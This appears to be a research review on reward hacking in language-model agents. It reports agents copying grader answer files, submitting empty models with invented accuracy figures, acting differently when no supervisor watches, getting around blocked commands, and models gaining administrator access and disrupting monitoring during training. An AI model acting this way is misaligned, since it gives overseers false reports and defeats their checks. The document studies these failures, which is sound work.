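Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. One example is the gibberish that reward models scored highly. Language-model agents have more ways to reward hack because they can run commands, read and edit files, and use the results to decide what to do next.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models use exploits when an honest solution is available. The tasks involve processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Each agent works in an isolated environment with a 15-minute limit, and its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. A separate program checks the answer against hidden data, and a set of rules searches the log of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and disagreed with the rules on three,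 and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight commands. The agent instead used two commands to list the task folder, find the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copy them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model to make predictions and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

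| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
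| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These are older models, so the rates don't describe current ones. Solving the harder versions honestly takes about twice as many commands (a median of 23 instead of 12), but the same shortcuts are open, and every model used them more often. Exploits also became much more common in tasks with at least five linked steps, where the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check. Both patterns suggest that agents weigh the shortcut against the effort and uncertainty of doing the task properly.

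DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and were first trained on the same text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the tasks 13.9 percent of the time and V3 0.6 percent. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 38 exploits in 275 scored runs for R1-Zero and two exploits for V3. The difference appeared in all four kinds of task. Thaman calls this strong evidence that exploits are associated with reinforcement learning, but not a clean test of its effect, because all of the later training differed.

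The agents don't seem to have been looking for failures. Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit justification, and the agents typically presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Written reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model, but these explanations are consistent with an agent trying to finish a task. A more serious case also suggests this. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked an outside platform, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

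### Small agents before and after training

The benchmark compares finished models, so it can't show how exploits emerge during training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied this with text versions of simple grid games. Each game has an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

One game, Boat Race, has a circular track of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. The designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns points for entering an arrow square in the right direction. But it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Another game, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut across a penalty square. An agent that takes the shortcut loses 30 points of observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but its hidden score falls by 30 either way.

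Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did very badly on both observed reward and hidden score. In Boat Race, their observed rewards were between −24 and −36. After training, the observed reward of the two largest models rose to about 22, but their hidden score ended near zero because they had learned to go back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

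Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning produced the difference between the two scores. It did not have to find any rare behaviour. In Boat Race, an agent that has just entered an arrow square and then chooses among the four possible moves at random has a one in 16 chance of stepping back and entering it again. Its chance of completing a lap, the intended behaviour, with eight correct moves in a row is one in 65,536. Çağatan and Zhao report that training never sampled a completed lap.

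The exploit, going back and forth, earned no more reward than completing laps, since an agent enters an arrow square every second step either way. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained agents got from the exploit. The trained agents learned the exploit because it came up first in training and earned more than the other attempts.

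Two of the four models took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor even before training. The model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 5.4 points per game lower on the hidden measure than on the observed one. Each unpunished crossing adds 30 points to that difference, so the model made nine in 50 games. By the same calculation, the model with 7 billion parameters made ten, and the other two made none.

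Larger models showed similar gaps without training on the games. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged an observed reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13 in Absent Supervisor. But the instructions described only the grid and the moves, not the goal or the rewards, so some of the bad behaviour may have been due to confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 and its observed reward from −20 to 7. Its original behaviour had scored poorly on both measures, so it was hardly an exploit.

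### Asking an optimizer to look for exploits

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, directly compare ordinary optimization with targeted search. They left the language model unchanged and optimized its instructions. A second, stronger model read some of the first model's answers and their scores, proposed better instructions, and kept the changes that raised the average score. The researchers ran one version in which the optimizer only had to raise the score and another in which they also asked it to look for reward hacks.

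The researchers built three tasks with known exploits. The first has multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scoring rewards that answer. In the second, users describe delusional beliefs, and the scoring rewards agreement if the user trusts AI uncritically. In the third, the model must link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own chain. An AI grader reads both the chain and the criticism, so the model can score higher by leaving out the criticism.

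On the multiple-choice questions, the ordinary optimizer usually found the exploit quickly, though asking it to look for hacks still raised the final score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary optimizer found the exploit much less often on the other two tasks, where only one of nine runs on each task produced instructions that made the model hack more than 60 percent of the time. This supports a weaker version of step 3, that searching for exploits helps to find them.

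Biddulph and Carroll say that the optimizers seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacking, probably because of their own safety training. So an optimizer's failure to suggest an exploit probably doesn't mean that the exploit was hard to find. Reinforcement learning has no such tendency. When they used it to train the model directly on the same scores, without mentioning exploits, the model learned to hack frequently on all three tasks. This took roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as optimizing the instructions.

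These exploits weren't rare either. Before any optimization, the model followed some of the misleading hints and agreed with some of the deluded users. In an earlier version of the word task, it rarely criticized its own answers, whatever its instructions. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask for criticism more forcefully before the model showed much honest behaviour that optimization could remove.

### How rare the agents' exploits are

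A test of whether agents find rare exploits needs to measure how rare they are. Random behaviour is a poor baseline for tasks like Thaman's, because an agent typing random characters would almost never copy the hidden answers or solve the task. A better baseline is how often the model takes the shortcut before reinforcement learning, which the benchmark doesn't measure. DeepSeek-V3 is the nearest substitute, although it had its own later training.

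If we use V3's rate anyway, the increase to 13.9 percent needs very little optimization. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 0.6 percent of attempts and the shortcut always gets the highest score. Keeping the best of 25 attempts would then select the shortcut about 14 percent of the time. R1-Zero's training didn't use this method or these tasks. The calculation only shows that a 23-fold increase is far too small to be evidence about exploits that start at one in a million.

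Thaman's attempt to close the shortcuts also suggests that the agents mostly used obvious ones. Restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and verifying the intermediate steps reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The agents still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before. If more obscure exploits had been easy to find, the agents would presumably have used them more often once the obvious ones were blocked. But they had only 15 minutes per task and no chance to learn from earlier attempts, so longer training in the protected environment might have given a different result.

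We can't tell from published examples how common exploits are. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, point out that METR's earlier reports of reward hacking describe particular tasks and set-ups and don't estimate how often frontier models hack rewards. The benchmark's percentages are similarly limited, because the same models exploited the harder versions of the tasks more often.

These agent studies don't support step 1, because nobody measured a gap between noise robustness and worst-case robustness in them, and several of the exploits were common from the start. The studies contradict step 4, the claim that optimizers with other goals don't reach failures, because reinforcement learning repeatedly reached them while optimizing only for a higher score. They wouldn't refute a version of step 4 limited to rare exploits.

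Biddulph and Carroll's experiments could hardly have tested this, because their longest type of training run used at most 160,000 answers. If the starting model takes a shortcut once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in such a run is about 15 percent. A run with 100 million answers would contain about 100 examples to reinforce. To test the limited version, researchers could build tasks with shortcuts that the starting model takes at known rates, from one in ten to one in a million, and record which ones the model learns to use during training.

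## What alignment researchers conclude about optimizers as adversaries

Step 4 of the reassuring argument is that optimizers with other goals don't reach failures. Alignment researchers who reject this step disagree about why exploits happen. Some blame a particular way of building agents, while others think strong optimization of any kind works like an attack. Others accept that training finds exploits but expect regular human feedback to remove them in time.

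### Wanting approval or wanting the thing itself

In a thought experiment from 2022, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son comes to value hard work. In the other, he cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans, which he predicts with a mental model of her. At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which unconsciously raises her rating of any plan that involves the gym, so the approval-seeking boy starts spending more time there and less on his work. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger errors in his model of her, such as a pattern of scribbles that it rates at ten million, when a good plan gets eight or nine. The boy who values hard work has no reason to make the scribbles, because making them isn't hard work.

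The researchers who use this example conclude that exploits come from making a high rating an agent's main goal. They think an agent that rates every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one has the same problem, even if the evaluator is part of the agent.

Alignment researchers assume that every practical evaluator makes errors. That fits the evidence so far, since reward models, AlphaFold2 and coarse simulations all overrated some bad options. They also assume that an agent seeking high ratings gains as much from an error as from real quality. This is exactly true in the heat-conduction problem, because the computed cost equals the true cost minus the squared simulation error.

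The argument also assumes that the agent will find the errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. Within a few hundred steps, the protein searches settled on designs that were predicted with high confidence but were mostly unusable. In Bukharin's tests, however, ordinary training against reward models produced serious failures on only 1 to 3 percent of prompts. Proponents of the argument accept that the danger varies in degree. Someone choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to come across a plan that is both disastrous and irresistible. The risk grows with the number and variety of plans the agent considers.

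Proponents also argue that simple goals don't help. They expect that a superintelligent agent that can choose any plan in the real world would fool an evaluator of flower planting or tic-tac-toe just as it would fool an evaluator of human welfare. If so, the difficulty lies in the design rather than in defining the goal, since winning at tic-tac-toe is easy to define.

The last part of the argument is that an agent with real values steers away from its own errors. Suppose an agent values diamonds and can foresee that tricking itself into overrating a plan would leave it with fewer diamonds. It then avoids that line of thought. Its values can be imperfect because they direct the search, and nothing searches for the inputs that would trigger them most strongly. For example, a person who likes sweets has many small habits connected with them, and would still like sweets after losing one, such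 as salivating at the word "candy". The design programs and game players described earlier can't test this part of the argument, because each of them only maximized a score.

### How an agent gets its values

Critics ask how the son came to value hard work in the first place. His mother's encouragement might instead have taught him to value difficult challenges, so that he enrolled in harder and harder courses and got worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants diamonds might mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. The agent could then pursue pictures wholeheartedly without fooling itself. Its plans would be fine by its own standards, but the developer would put them in the failure set. On this account, the design removes the conflict within the agent but not the conflict between the agent and its developer.

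Proponents reply that an agent that maximizes ratings can go wrong if even one possible plan is wildly overrated. They say values only have to work in the situations the agent meets, and the agent can avoid situations where they work badly. Critics accept that an agent can tolerate a missing or weakened value. They don't think this helps when training has added a wrong value, because a capable agent will pursue it as effectively as a right one.

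The Boat Race experiment supports the critics, because training taught the agents an exploit even though their instructions never mentioned rewards. Proponents say their argument concerns a trained agent's goals, not the algorithm that trains it. But that algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, including errors, so an agent can learn an exploit even if reward is not its goal. Choosing a better kind of goal therefore helps only if developers can control which goals their training produces.

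### Testing whether models side with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether training makes models more like the approval-seeking son. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and changed what each version believed about its *grader*, the program or model that scores its work.

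To do this, they trained two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while the user or developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy wrote comprehensions. If the first copy used them 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the *grader gap* would be 50 percentage points. If the model simply tended to write comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. If it followed the user's preference over the grader's, the gap would be negative.

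The grader gap generally grew from the early versions of o3 to the late ones. It stayed near zero when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer. The method also gave the expected result on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 without the training, although a second such model changed much less.

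Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's honesty depended much less on that belief.

In this run, reinforcement learning made the model more like an agent that wants approval. This is evidence against the hope that training will produce the better kind of agent by default. It doesn't show that the model searched for errors in its grader, since the documents described what the grader would reward. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification.

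Researchers still disagree about how much reward hacking comes from such a motive. One defender of the 2022 argument pointed out in 2025 that most known cases are unintended ways of completing a task, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and don't show that a model wants reward itself. But the defender had come to think reward-seeking more likely, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen the idea. In a 2026 debate, another writer argued that many bad habits of coding models are reflexes left over from training, which persist even when the user plainly dislikes them. But a pure reflex shouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader reverse, and the grader gap measures such a reversal, so reflexes can't explain all of the behavior.

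### Optimization pressure as an attacker

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by researchers at FAR AI, examines the relationship between two systems rather than the motives of one. Its main concern is the case mentioned earlier, in which training rewards a main system through a flawed helper. The attacker can then be as simple as the training algorithm, which has no intentions. The researchers' ratings, which they call subjective, are as follows.

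| How developers use the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge difficult work (scalable oversight) | Medium | High | High |
| As a source of examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As an imitator that consults copies of itself (iterated amplification) | High | Low | Medium |
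| As an auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation carries little risk because the main system has no incentive to cause errors in the helper, but it limits the main system to roughly human performance. Iterated amplification is meant to exceed that level by having a model query copies of itself. The model has detailed information about its own weaknesses, so it could exploit the copies, but it has an incentive to avoid questions they would get wrong.

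The evidence on reward models supports the high incentive in the first row, but incentive alone is a poor guide to how often exploits occur. Bukharin's ordinary training and Zhang's gibberish experiment both optimized for high reward-model scores, but only Zhang's much freer search regularly produced serious failures, so the freedom of the search also matters. FAR AI's ratings partly account for this by including ability, which depends on the main system's computing power and its information about the helper.

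The last row of the table shows how an incentive can arise by accident. An auditing tool that only inspects a finished model gives the model no training signal. But if a model fails the audit, its developers will probably adjust the training and try again, since a large model is expensive to abandon. Suppose the tool wrongly passes 5 percent of bad models, and every new attempt produces another bad model with an independent chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64 percent. FAR AI's researchers compare this leak to overfitting to a test set.

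The same thing happens whenever someone selects among many options. A publisher who tests thousands of headlines and keeps those with the most clicks may end up with misleading ones, even if nobody wanted to mislead readers. One reader of this argument doubted that it has much to do with the tiny changes that fool image classifiers. The doubt is reasonable, because a misleading headline that attracts clicks is an exploit, while a misclassified image is usually just a failure.

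### Why FAR AI expects the weakness to last

FAR AI's argument also depends on helpers remaining vulnerable. Its researchers wrote in 2023 that they knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of DensePure, a leading defence for image classifiers. It guaranteed correct labels on 77.8 percent of ImageNet pictures against very small changes, but on 54.6 percent against changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. The best undefended classifier was right on 91 percent of unaltered pictures. DensePure also lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures, so developers who want the most capable system have a reason to leave it out.

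The Go experiments give stronger support, because programs for two-player games are built to withstand an opponent, and new attackers still beat every defence. Bukharin's reward models resisted the targeted search only after training on its results. Similarly, a defended Go program usually beat the attackers it had trained against.

FAR AI's researchers gave a 20 percent chance that someone would solve the problem before *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, a 45 percent chance that the solution would come afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it would never come. By "solved" they meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. The problem could still count as solved if an attacker could always trick an AI system into a trade 10 percent too generous. As reasons for optimism, they noted that more capable systems are often more robust, and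 that some current weaknesses may just be incompetence that will disappear as systems improve.

### Is accuracy on current answers enough?

In the discussion of FAR AI's essay, one participant argued that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model only has to be accurate, on average, for answers the language model currently gives, so it doesn't need to be robust. If training starts to exploit an error, the resulting answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and their judgments correct the reward model. The corrected reward model will have other errors, but training only needs to go a little further before the next correction. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human feedback. The KL penalty helps by keeping the language model from moving too far between corrections.

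The work of Aouad and colleagues suggests a limit of about ln M nats of divergence for M comparisons, which shows why this could work. A single batch of 300,000 comparisons allows about 13 nats. If developers instead collect ten batches of 30,000, each on the latest model's answers, and the limit applies afresh each time, each batch allows about 10 nats, or roughly 100 in total. This estimate is rough because divergences don't simply add up and a model's answers become more alike as it trains. Still, it suggests that feedback collected as the model trains may achieve much more than the same amount collected in advance.

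The main objection to this argument is that the number of corrections might be enormous. If each correction taught the reward model something general, the number needed might be roughly proportional to the difficulty of the task. If people had to correct most exploits individually, the number could grow exponentially, and it would be simpler to have them score every answer. Bukharin's results support the first possibility, since about 1,000 bad examples let ordinary training run two to three times as long. In Go, however, each round of attack revealed only one or two of the many ways to use a ring, which supports the second.

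Speed is a second problem. The participant expected reinforcement learning mostly to bring out abilities that a language model already has, which takes little training. A critic answered that teaching a model to outperform people would take many more steps, and that training would find exploits faster than people could label them.

Everyone in the exchange accepted that the method fails if exploits fool the people giving feedback. Wen and colleagues later showed that this happens even with modest models. In their study, paid judges accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. People can also fail to notice exploits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI learned of it only when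 the system crashed. The company removed the access and fixed the flaws, but days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

New data also doesn't help unless someone corrects it. OpenAI trained a model using a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. According to Rogero, OpenAI then used the resulting answers to train further models, and several of them began mentioning such creatures excessively.

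One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that such errors matter much for safety, arguing that a model that exploits its reward model mostly produces worse answers, which companies have commercial reasons to fix. The participant worried that a mistaken reward might create a harmful tendency inside the model, and that later corrections would teach the model to hide this tendency instead of removing it. Anthropic has since found some evidence for this. Rogero reports that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

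The critic also suggested a way to keep the language model from retaining bad behavior it learned from mistaken rewards. Developers would train the language model for a while, then use people's judgments of its answers to correct the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and repeat the training, moving on only when people approved of the result. This would require much more computation and feedback, but developers could tell from the extra amount how much harm the reward model's errors were doing.

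### Facts in dispute and rival designs

Much of this disagreement depends on how often exploits succeed, and the available figures vary widely. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by a later Claude model on a coding benchmark. The auditor classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as coming from finding a known answer instead of working one out. The research organization Transluce judged that nearly 2 percent of records of ordinary coding sessions contained severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight.

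These figures come from different models and tasks and use different definitions, so they don't show a trend. They also partly measure how easy it was to find an answer online. It's also unclear whether more capable models exploit more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and another benchmark found the same pattern except among Claude models. A third found less reward hacking in more capable models.

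The parties also disagree about how far optimizers move from familiar behavior. Lamparth's language model stayed fluent and accurate on factual questions after 600 steps of training with a KL penalty, which fits the view that training stays close to what people have checked. Agents with tools seem to move further. Rogero notes that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. An average divergence measured on text might miss such a change, since a harmful command can be short and look ordinary.

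Better measurements of frequency and distance could settle some of these questions, but not the choice of design. Supporters of the 2022 argument want agents that care about outcomes, and think the search for an evaluator that nobody can fool is hopeless. FAR AI's researchers favour methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers. One such method would keep an auditing tool separate from training and use several independent tools, so that an exploit against one doesn't defeat them all.

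Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes nearly the opposite of the first approach. A spillway lets excess water leave a dam safely, and the researchers hope to direct reward hacking into a motive that does little harm. They would train a model to want a high score under whatever scoring rule it believes applies. After release, developers could promise it the maximum score as long as it didn't behave dangerously, so it would have nothing to gain from an exploit.

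This plan accepts that training may produce agents that seek approval, as it seems to have done with o3, and tries to make that approval easy to provide. It works only if the model believes the promise. Højmark and colleagues used extra training to change their models' beliefs because models can distrust what their instructions say about a grader. A developer using the spillway would therefore have to train the model to trust such promises, and then prevent anyone else from making false ones.
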